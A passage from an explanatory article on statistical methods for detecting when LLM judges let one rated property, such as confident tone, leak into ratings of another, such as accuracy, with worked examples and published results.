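Saal and colleagues also relay a distinction by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson between weak and strong halo effects. In the weak form, a general evaluation fills in for missing or ambiguous evidence about a specific trait. In the strong form, it changes the rating of that trait even when the rater has enough evidence to judge it independently. Scores alone can't demonstrate the strong form; that takes an experiment. A judge that rates accuracy from tone because it can't check the facts can produce the same scores as one that has the facts and still responds to tone.

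### Removing item quality with a Rasch model

Good essays tend to be good in several ways at once, so a correlation between criteria is more suspicious if it remains after we subtract each essay's overall quality from its scores. Sunkavalli did this for 12 judges and 977 Portuguese-language essays written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on the exam's five competencies, using a scale of 0 to 200 in steps of 40 for each competency.

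The method starts with a many-facet Rasch model. This is a statistical model in which the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency add up on one scale to determine how likely each score is. Sunkavalli's version is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of a given score and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the score one step below it. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ the effect of the repetition (first, second or third scoring) and τₖ the difficulty of that step. Each essay has one θ, estimated from all the judges' scores on all five competencies.

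In an invented example, an essay's θ is 1.0, the judge's severity is 0.4, the competency's difficulty is 0.2 and the effect of the repetition is 0. The five steps have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For the step from 80 to 120, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 0 − 0 = 0.4, so a score of 120 is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely as a score of 80. Repeating this for every step gives the probabilities of all six scores, and these give a mean score of 116 with a standard deviation of 39. If the judge actually gave 160, the standardised residual is (160 − 116)/39, or about 1.1, so the score is higher than the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty can explain.

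Each judge now has a column of residuals for each competency. The five competencies form ten pairs, and a judge's residual correlation is the average of the correlations between the paired columns. It is high when a judge that scores an essay unexpectedly well on one competency tends to do so on the others. It is therefore closely related to the interaction between rater and person rated in the list above.

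Before the adjustment, the average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the 12 judges. Afterwards it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26. The table shows each judge's residual correlation and its agreement with the human total scores.

| Judge | Residual correlation | Correlation with human total |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.50 |
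| Nova Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Nova Lite | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Nova Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree equally well with the human totals, but Nova Pro's residual correlation is two and a half times as high. That difference matters if students will receive separate feedback on each competency.

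The value 0.38 does not measure the amount of leakage, partly because of an older objection to statistical corrections for halo. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) criticised a proposal to remove a rater's overall evaluation from the specific ratings. It argued that specific qualities ought to be related to overall performance and that the correction inevitably removes some true variance. The Rasch adjustment is less crude, because θ comes from the whole panel of judges, but a single θ per essay can still make leakage look larger or smaller than it is.

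Removing an essay's estimated overall quality, θ, from its scores can hide leakage that the judges share. If all 12 judges give longer essays extra marks on every competency, the model assigns those essays a higher θ, and the residuals don't show the leakage. The residuals can also reflect real differences in quality. Suppose two competencies both depend on how well a student argues. An essay with strong arguments and weak grammar will then have high residuals on both, even if the judge rated each one correctly. A judge that gives credit for a real strength the rest of the panel missed will have high residuals on every competency.

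The size of the residual correlation also depends on which raters' scores the model includes. Sunkavalli found that the same trained human raters had residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores. This is probably because a small group of raters' own impressions of an essay largely determine its θ, so subtracting θ also removes the halo that the residuals should show. The problem is worse with a single judge. If five ratings contain only independent random error, subtracting each item's average produces correlations of −0.25, so zero is the wrong baseline. After a matched check reversed the study's own comparison of judges with trained raters, Sunkavalli concluded that values from different calibrations or instruments are not comparable.

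The Rasch model also fitted the essay scores poorly. Infit, a measure of fit that should be near 1, ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. The model assumes that scores are independent of one another once it has accounted for quality, severity and difficulty, and halo violates this assumption. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description of the scores. For our purposes, the residual correlation is most useful for comparing judges that scored the same items in the same analysis.

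### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

Many judges also give an overall verdict, which can be checked against their ratings of individual criteria. If a rubric defines quality as five criteria, the five ratings should largely determine the verdict. If they don't, the judge may be responding to a property outside the rubric.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran this check on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. They had the judge compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, consider how much weight each criterion deserved for the task, and then give an overall verdict. Each of these six judgments became a score from 1 to 5. They then fitted the regression

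o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + e

where o is the overall score, the f's are the criterion scores and the β's are the weights that fit best. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of prediction) / (sum of squared deviations of o from its mean)

A second regression added the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair, to allow for weights that vary. The unexplained variance is the variance left over by the better-fitting of the two regressions.

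| Judge | Explained by the linear regression | Unexplained after adding squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 51.9% |
| QwQ 32B, no reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, no reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues give the average unexplained share as about 55%, but the eight results in the table (rows with ranges hold two each) average 61.5%. Adding a ninth result brings the average to 55%. For that result, they converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, which give each model a single rating, before running the regression, and it left 0% unexplained. They regard this perfect fit as a warning that Elo hides the inconsistency of the individual verdicts.

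Some of the unexplained variance may come from the judge following its instructions to choose weights for each task, because the regression uses one formula for all the questions. For example, a judge might decide purely on correctness for half the questions and purely on style for the other half. If correctness and style are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best single formula gives each a weight of 0.5 and explains only 50% of the variance, although every verdict follows from the criteria. The researchers' program also added noise by recording "no preference" when it couldn't extract a rating from the output. This happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1's ratings in the two no-reasoning settings, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini.

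The study also found that, in one setting, the rank correlations between criteria, averaged over the four judges, exceeded 0.93 for most pairs. If five criteria all correlated at 0.93, the largest principal component would explain 94% of the variance, so the rubric would in effect measure one thing. Feuer and colleagues call this pattern of high correlations factor collapse and take it to mean that the judges can't meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

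Leakage may well contribute to the high correlations, but the design also makes them likely for other reasons. The models compared in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. An answer from OPT-125M is likely to be incorrect, incomplete and badly written all at once, which produces a strong true correlation. The rubric's criteria also overlap. According to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and correctness includes following the prompt's instructions on style, so a judge that applied the rubric faithfully would give correlated ratings.

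If the correlations of 0.93 hold within individual verdicts, shifting weights can't explain much of the missing variance, because the ratings are nearly identical and it hardly matters which one the judge relies on. For the example judge that switches between correctness and style, the single formula would explain 96.5% of the variance. If the correlations instead reflect differences between strong and weak models, they are weaker evidence of whether the judge distinguishes the criteria within a given answer.

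R² can be high even when a judge doesn't build its verdict from separate ratings. Suppose a judge forms one impression of an answer and reports it as the overall score, then reports it for each of five criteria with a little random error added to each. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the impression, the criteria correlate at 0.8 and explain 95% of the variance in the overall score, so R² would indicate near-perfect adherence to the rubric despite severe halo.

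Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested this distinction between scores that can be decomposed and verdicts that the judge has actually composed. They used four models with three prompts on four datasets, covering summaries, dialogues and essays, and asked four questions:

- Can the attribute scores reconstruct the overall score? They can, with R² between 0.755 and 0.934.
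- Are the implied weights stable and similar to those of humans? The ordering of the attributes differed sharply from the human one. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20.
- Do the attribute scores have real diagnostic value?
- Does the judge respond when someone makes one attribute worse? Bhat and Varma degraded specific traits and concluded that a decomposable score doesn't imply sensitivity to its parts.

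Five attributes make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.20 would mean that six pairs are in the same order as for humans and four are reversed. The structure imposed by the rubric explained 38.4% of the variance in how the judges combined attributes, and the choice of model only 2.2%. That could help explain why Bhat and Varma's R² values are so much higher than most of those on Arena-Hard Auto, although the tasks and judges differed too. A team that finds suspicious correlations may therefore learn more by changing the rubric than the model.

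### Reliability coefficients also describe the items

Feuer and colleagues checked each criterion's consistency across the benchmark's questions with Cronbach's alpha, a measure from educational testing. Alpha is high when models that do well on one question also do well on the others. To measure discriminant validity, or how distinct the criteria are, they used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio. It divides the average correlation between two criteria by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each. If ratings correlate at 0.6 across two criteria and at 0.8 within each, the ratio is 0.75. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means the criteria are too hard to distinguish. Completeness, correctness and style had alphas of about 0.90 or more, but were only moderately distinct from the other criteria.

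Neither measure separates the judge's effect on the scores from the items' effect. A true correlation between two properties raises the heterotrait–monotrait ratio just as leakage does. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the problem for internal consistency, using answers whose correct ratings are known. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which claims were present. The output was usable for 180 answers, and the judge was wrong on 4.72% of its decisions. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the error-free labels. A perfect judge would therefore have received almost the same value, so 0.52 can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

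The KR-20 coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the number of claims varied between answers.

The judge's errors can also raise the coefficient, which matters more for detecting leakage. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Because they tended to cluster within answers and questions, it averaged 0.522. Halo produces this kind of clustering, because a judge with a favourable impression of an answer will wrongly credit it with several claims at once. A high consistency coefficient may therefore be partly due to halo. Zhu makes a similar point about Feuer and colleagues' use of alpha. Comparing judges on the same benchmark removes the influence of the items, but the judge with the highest alpha is not necessarily the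 most accurate.

### Finding a suspect pair of criteria

The judge's scores are most practical for choosing which pair of criteria to put through a more expensive test. That requires looking at each pair separately, because an average can hide a large problem. For example, a judge with five criteria could have a residual correlation of 0.60 for accuracy and tone and 0.10 for each of the other nine pairs. Its average would be 0.15, which matches the two judges with the lowest averages in Sunkavalli's table.

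Evenly high residual correlations across all pairs of properties, the pattern that made Thorndike suspicious, suggest that a general impression is affecting all the ratings. A single pair with a much higher correlation than the rest suggests either a specific leak between those two ratings or an overlap in their definitions, and reading the rubric may show which.

Comparing judges also helps, as long as they rated the same items with the same rubric. If accuracy and tone have a high residual correlation for every judge, the cause may be the items or the rubric, though it could also be a weakness the judges share. If only one judge's ratings show the correlation, that judge is the more likely cause. Even then, you can't tell from the scores whether tone is leaking into accuracy or accuracy into tone.

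## How do human ratings expose leakage?

Human ratings of the same items estimate each property without relying on the judge. A researcher can then check whether the judge's accuracy ratings follow the human ratings of confidence more closely than the true correlation between accuracy and confidence explains.

The simplest tool is a table with the judge's ratings down the side and the human ratings across the top. The table below uses the two invented judges from earlier. Accuracy (A) and confidence (B) correlate at 0.6 across the answers. The leaky judge's accuracy rating is 0.6A + 0.3B plus random error, and the clean judge's is 0.78A plus random error. For now, we assume that the human ratings contain no error and that both judges rate confidence as 0.8B plus random error, with no leakage from accuracy.

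| | Human accuracy rating | Human confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky judge's accuracy rating | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Clean judge's accuracy rating | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Either judge's confidence rating | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The judges differ only in how closely their accuracy ratings follow the human ratings of confidence. The clean judge's 0.47 comes entirely from the true correlation between accuracy and confidence, while the leaky judge's 0.66 consists of 0.36 from that correlation (0.6 × 0.6) and 0.30 from leakage. Even a clean judge's ratings should therefore correlate somewhat with the wrong property, so the problem is to decide how much correlation indicates leakage.

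### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) extended this kind of table to include every correlation among several traits, each measured by several methods. They argued that any score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, and they cited Thorndike's halo as the first known case of a method distorting scores. They noted that each rater can count as a method. The judge and a human panel can therefore be the two methods, with accuracy and confidence as the traits.

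This is the leaky judge's matrix, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Judge: accuracy | Judge: confidence | Humans: accuracy | Humans: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: accuracy | (0.67) | | | |
| Judge: confidence | 0.53 | (0.64) | | |
| Humans: accuracy | 0.78 | 0.48 | (1.00) | |
| Humans: confidence | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | (1.00) |

Campbell and Fiske called the correlations between different methods' measures of the same trait validity values. Here these are 0.78 and 0.80. They set out four criteria:

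- A validity value should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth investigating. This is the test of convergent validity.
- It should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The 0.78 should exceed both 0.66 and 0.48.
- It should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The 0.78 should exceed both 0.53 and 0.60.
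- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations within each method and across methods. If human ratings of fluency correlate more with coherence than with relevance, the judge's should too. This needs at least three traits.

All the criteria except the convergent one test discriminant validity. The leaky judge passes every criterion that applies to two traits, despite a leakage of 0.3. The criteria only check which correlations are larger, so they detect only severe failures. If the human ratings had no error, the judge's accuracy rating would correlate more strongly with human ratings of confidence than with human ratings of accuracy only if b were larger than a, meaning that tone affected the judge's accuracy rating more than accuracy did.

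Some real measures fail these criteria. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with the test of that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Someone who saw only the ratings could have taken the high correlations for a real connection between courtesy and honesty.

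Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Comparing ratings from two prompts to one model is closer to a check of reliability. A second language model is a weak substitute for a human panel because it may respond to tone in the same way as the first.

Researchers can also apply the matrix to human raters. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) did this for the three experts who rated SummEval, treating each expert as a method. One expert's ratings of different aspects generally correlated less than different experts' ratings of the same aspect. The exception was coherence and relevance. Each expert's ratings of these two aspects correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, close to the correlations between experts on either aspect (0.69 to 0.81). The experts' ratings may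 therefore contain leakage, which complicates using them as a reference.

### Cross-aspect agreement on SummEval

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind for language models in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had GPT-3.5 rate SummEval's summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, writing an analysis before each rating, and averaged 20 samples per rating. They reported two signs of confusion. GPT-3.5's ratings of one aspect sometimes agreed better with the experts' ratings of a clearly different aspect than with their ratings of the same aspect, with fluency and relevance as the example. Most of the correlations among GPT-3.5's four ratings were also significantly higher than those among the experts' ratings. Hu and colleagues read some of the analyses and found that GPT-3.5 had considered other aspects when assessing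 the one it was rating.

They repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained specifically to evaluate text. The table gives the correlation between each judge's ratings and the experts' ratings of the same aspect.

| Judge | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.406 | 0.581 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 0.588 | 0.752 | 0.632 |
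| Prometheus | 0.298 | 0.352 | 0.376 | 0.343 | 0.342 |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts much better than GPT-3.5 did, but Hu and colleagues judged that it confused aspects more severely. Convergent validity can therefore improve while discriminant validity gets worse. All three judges are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Random error in the human ratings can make a judge's ratings of one aspect agree better with the human ratings of another, even without leakage. Suppose fluency and relevance truly correlate at 0.8, and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.4 for fluency and 0.8 for relevance. A judge that rated fluency perfectly would correlate at 0.63 with the human fluency ratings and 0.72 with the human relevance ratings. On SummEval, though, the experts agreed less about relevance than about fluency. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's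 alpha of 0.398 for relevance and 0.588 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Random error could therefore help explain why a judge's relevance ratings agree better with the human fluency ratings, but not why its fluency ratings agree better with the human relevance ratings.

The higher correlations among the model's ratings are also ambiguous. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human consistency ratings and 88% of the fluency ratings were 5 out of 5. Ratings that vary this little tend to correlate weakly. Averaging 20 samples also removes much of the random error from a model's ratings, which raises the correlations among them. The comparison can also miss leakage. In the invented matrix, the leaky judge's two ratings correlate at 0.53, less than the 0.60 between the human ratings, because random error in the judge's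 ratings lowers the correlation by more than leakage raises it.

The human and model raters also did slightly different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that SummEval's annotators assessed five summaries side by side, while studies of model judges have had the models assess summaries one at a time or in pairs, often on different scales.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on SummEval with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest parallel is *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), on the writing of second-language learners. GPT-4.1's overall score correlated at 0.927 with human ratings of linguistic complexity, while its complexity score correlated at only 0.848. Qwen 2.5's overall score correlated at 0.754 with human ratings of the learner's willingness, while its willingness score correlated at only 0.457. The paper gives real correlations among the aspects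 and a halo effect as possible explanations. In either case, a score for general proficiency can be mistaken for a good score of a specific aspect. A simple control is to ask the judge for an overall score and correlate it with the human ratings of the target property. If the overall score correlates as well as the dedicated rating does, agreement with humans is no evidence that the judge has isolated the property.

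### Verbosity and self-reports in 25 models

Some contaminating properties can be measured without a rater. For length, a program can count the words in each answer, and a researcher can compare how closely the judge's ratings and the human ratings follow the count. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this with 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the responses for five properties, including verbosity, and no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses.

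The judges' verbosity ratings, averaged by model, correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated with it at 0.44. Contreras interprets this as judges' known bias toward length. But the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, so random error must have weakened their correlation considerably. Correcting for it gives 0.44 / √0.31, or about 0.79, which removes most of the gap. The uncorrected 0.44 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.73, because there were only 25 models. Length is also partly a legitimate sign of verbosity, since Contreras defines verbosity by unrequested material such as disclaimers and preambles, which add words. The judges' ratings follow length closely, but most of that correlation could come from the overlap in meaning between verbosity and length.

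Contreras also had the models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges and humans agreed with each other at 0.59. This suggests that the judges' ratings and the self-reports share something that the human ratings don't, perhaps a common picture of what a good assistant is like. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the correlation between self-reports and judges, which was 0.67 after controlling for them.

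This result is weaker than the verbosity one. It appeared for only one of five properties, and the p-value of 0.042 is not corrected for multiple comparisons. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.26. Contreras also tested whether a single shared factor could explain all three correlations. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two, which Contreras puts at 0.32. The observed 0.18 is lower, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so a single factor can't be ruled out. If the effect is real, adding more judges wouldn't reveal it, because they would all share it.

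### Regressing the judge's rating on both human ratings

A correlation with the wrong property mixes leakage with true correlation. A regression can separate them. It predicts the judge's accuracy rating from the human ratings of both properties:

J = b₀ + b₁H₁ + b₂H₂ + e

where J is the judge's accuracy rating, H₁ the human accuracy rating, H₂ the human confidence rating and e the prediction error. The estimate of leakage is b₂. It answers a concrete question: among answers that humans consider equally accurate, does the judge give higher accuracy ratings to the more confident ones?

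When all the ratings are standardised, three correlations are enough to calculate it:

b₂ = (r(J,H₂) − r(J,H₁) × r(H₁,H₂)) / (1 − r(H₁,H₂)²)

The product in the numerator is what the correlation between ratings and confidence would be for a judge without leakage. The formula gives the correct b₂ for both judges. For the leaky judge, b₂ = (0.66 − 0.78 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.30. For the clean judge, the numerator is 0.468 − 0.468, so b₂ is 0.

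To find the direction of the leakage, which the judge's scores alone can't show, the researcher runs a second regression that predicts the judge's confidence rating from the same two human ratings. The coefficient of the human accuracy rating is (0.48 − 0.80 × 0.6) / 0.64 = 0, so for the leaky judge, confidence leaks into accuracy but not the other way around. Adding word count as a predictor keeps the effect of length out of b₂.

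### False leakage from an unreliable reference

So far, the human ratings have been perfect. Suppose instead that the human accuracy rating has a reliability of 0.7, while the human confidence rating is still free of error. Random error now weakens the correlations that involve human accuracy by a factor of √0.7. The clean judge's correlation with it falls from 0.78 to 0.653, and the correlation between the two human ratings falls from 0.6 to 0.502. The clean judge's correlation with confidence is still 0.468. The regression then gives

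b₂ = (0.468 − 0.653 × 0.502) / (1 − 0.502²) = 0.19

This judge has no leakage. But with 500 answers, the standard error of the coefficient would be about 0.04, so most researchers would report clear evidence of leakage.

The error arises because holding the human accuracy rating fixed doesn't hold accuracy fixed. Among the answers that the human panel rated 7 for accuracy, some deserved an 8 and others a 6. Since accurate answers in this set tend to be confident, the confident answers among the 7s are on average more accurate than the hesitant ones. The clean judge detects this difference and rates them higher. The regression attributes the higher ratings to confidence, because it is the only remaining predictor correlated with the differences in accuracy that the panel missed.

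If R is the reliability of the human accuracy rating and ρ the true correlation, the estimate is

b₂ = b + aρ(1 − R) / (1 − ρ²R)

where a and b are the judge's real responses to accuracy and confidence. The second term is the false leakage. It disappears only if the reference is perfect, if the two properties are uncorrelated or if the judge doesn't respond to accuracy.

| Reliability of the human accuracy rating | Clean judge: apparent leakage | Leaky judge: apparent leakage |
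|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

When the reference ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a judge with no leakage looks almost the same as the leaky judge does when compared with a perfect reference. A reliability of 0.7 is not unusually low. If the alphas from *Rating Roulette* are roughly the reliability of one SummEval expert, the average of three experts has a reliability of about 0.92 for consistency, 0.81 for fluency and 0.66 for relevance.

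Random error in the human confidence rating has the opposite effect and makes real leakage look smaller. If that rating has a reliability of 0.7 and the accuracy rating is perfect, the leaky judge's coefficient drops from 0.30 to 0.21. Researchers are therefore especially likely to find leakage that isn't there when their human confidence rating is reliable but their accuracy rating isn't.

Statisticians have long known that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave some of its influence behind. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it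 felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a significant correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time.

Collecting more items makes the mistake more likely, because the false coefficient stays the same size while its standard error shrinks. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with correlations of only 0.2 and 30,000 observations, the false positive rate is 25% at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% at a reliability of 0.4, instead of the intended 5%. The rate is highest at moderate reliabilities, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, because a very noisy measure leaves too little correlation to detect.

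The regression would give the same false leakage whatever the reason for the correlation between the two properties. Knowledge might make a writer both accurate and confident, or getting the facts right might itself make the writer confident. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that different causal explanations can imply the same correlations and call for the same statistical test.

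### Correcting for unreliable ratings

The most direct remedy is to average the ratings of several people. If one rater has a reliability of R and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.7, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.88, five gives 0.92 and ten gives 0.96. The clean judge's false leakage falls from 0.19 with one rater to 0.09 with three, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with ten. Adding raters reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, and it doesn't correct any bias that all the raters share.

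Disattenuation removes the effect of random error by dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability of each human rating involved. For the clean judge, 0.653 / √0.7 = 0.78 and 0.502 / √0.7 = 0.6, and putting these into the formula for b₂ gives 0 again. The judge's own reliability needs no correction here, because random error in the rating being predicted makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

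The result depends heavily on the reliability estimate. If the true reliability is 0.7 but the researcher assumes 0.8, the clean judge still has an apparent leakage of 0.09. If the researcher assumes 0.6, it comes out at −0.13, as though the judge marked confident answers down. It is therefore worth calculating how unreliable the human accuracy rating would have to be for the leakage to vanish altogether:

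R₀ = r(J,H₁) × r(H₁,H₂) / r(J,H₂)

This assumes that the confidence rating is free of error. For the clean judge, R₀ is 0.70, which is the actual reliability of the human accuracy ratings, so error in those ratings can explain its apparent leakage. For the leaky judge, R₀ is 0.50, so evidence that the human accuracy ratings have a reliability above 0.50 is evidence of real leakage, even if their exact reliability is unknown.

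Latent-variable models estimate the reliabilities and the leakage together. They treat true accuracy and true confidence as unobserved variables and each person's rating as a noisy indicator of one of them. With two human raters per property, the model is

- first accuracy rater = λ₁A + u₁
- second accuracy rater = λ₂A + u₂
- first confidence rater = λ₃B + u₃
- second confidence rater = λ₄B + u₄
- judge's accuracy rating = aA + bB + e

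where each λ describes how strongly a rater responds to the property and each u is that rater's error. The fitting procedure looks for the values that best reproduce all the observed correlations. Two raters' agreement on accuracy shows how noisy they are, and the estimate of b takes this into account. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, the general family to which this one belongs, because they keep the rate of false positives at its intended level when their assumptions hold. The price is a surprisingly large sample. Similar methods are now part of the multitrait-multimethod tradition, where an extended framework by Marsh and colleagues uses latent correlations.

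The key assumption is that the errors are unrelated. If the same person rates an answer's accuracy and its confidence, a favourable impression could raise both ratings, and the simple model above would treat that shared error as part of the true correlation. Having different people rate the two properties makes the assumption more plausible.

### Modelling the gap between judge and humans

Bridge, a statistical framework from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, takes a related approach. It assumes that behind every rating lies a continuous score, which cutoffs convert into a grade such as 3 or 4. The judge's underlying score is

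Zˡ = βZʰ + γX

where Zʰ is the underlying human score, X is a measured feature of the answer and γ is the effect of that feature on the judge beyond what the human score explains. X can be something simple, such as length or sentiment, or a quality such as creativity or factuality, and a model can include several features at once. If the human score is for accuracy and X measures confidence of tone, γ plays the same role as the leakage coefficient b.

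Nobody observes Zʰ or Zˡ directly, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the model in three steps. First, they find the probability that the judge gives each possible grade, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many ratings. They then find the underlying scores and cutoffs that best reproduce these probabilities. Finally, they fit a regression that predicts the human grades from the judge's underlying scores and the features. In large samples, the estimate of γ follows a normal distribution, so they can formally test whether γ is zero. Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six judges on two benchmarks, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, and the corrected scores matched human ratings better than the raw ones. The corrections improved predictions even when the model included no features.

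Bridge predicts the human grades, so random error in them doesn't create false leakage as it does when they are a predictor. But the equation for Zˡ has no error term, so the features must account for every systematic difference between the judge and the humans. Suppose we fit a simple linear version to the leaky judge, with perfect human ratings. If all of the judge's error is random variation that averages out over repeated calls, the estimate of γ is 0.30, which is correct. If the judge instead makes the same mistake every time it sees a given answer, the estimate is −0.22. The judge's rating is then an imperfect guide to accuracy, and confident answers tend to be more accurate than the rating alone would predict. The fitted model therefore implies that the judge undervalues confidence, although it actually overvalues it.

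Maia Polo and colleagues designed Bridge to measure deviations from human judgment, and they argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences if the goal is agreement with people. This limits its use for detecting leakage, because if emphatic wording raises human accuracy ratings as much as it raises the judge's, γ can be zero even though both sets of ratings are contaminated.

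## What if the human ratings leak as well?

Bridge is not the only method that can miss leakage shared by people and judges. Every comparison with human ratings has this weakness.

Suppose each person's accuracy rating follows the leaky judge's formula, 0.6A + 0.3B plus random error, while the clean judge's rating is still 0.78A plus random error. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and a panel's average rating.

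| People on the panel | Leaky judge | Clean judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The leaky judge agrees with the panel more than the other judge does at every panel size, although both judges correlate equally well with true accuracy. Averaging the panel's ratings reduces random error but leaves the 0.3B term, which is the same for every rater.

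The regression from the last section fails too. If the panel's average rating is a_H A + b_H B, with no random error left, the estimate of a judge's leakage is

b₂ = b − (a / a_H) b_H

where a and b are the judge's coefficients, as before. For the leaky judge this is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. For the clean judge it is −0.39, as if the judge marked confident answers down. Correcting for unreliability doesn't help, because researchers usually estimate reliability from agreement between raters, and a shared response to tone counts as agreement.

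### Confident wording and human judgments of error

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether people have this bias. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, producing 1,500 answers in total. Except in a baseline condition, the models received a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked whether each answer contained particular types of error, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

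The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used the results as expert annotations. The table shows the crowdworkers' error rate minus the experts', in percentage points. It excludes refusals because the cautious instruction had raised them from 3.5% to 24%.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors | Misstating the request | Repetition |
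|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −5.3 | −7.9 | −1.6 |
| None | −16.2 | −10.6 | −1.8 |
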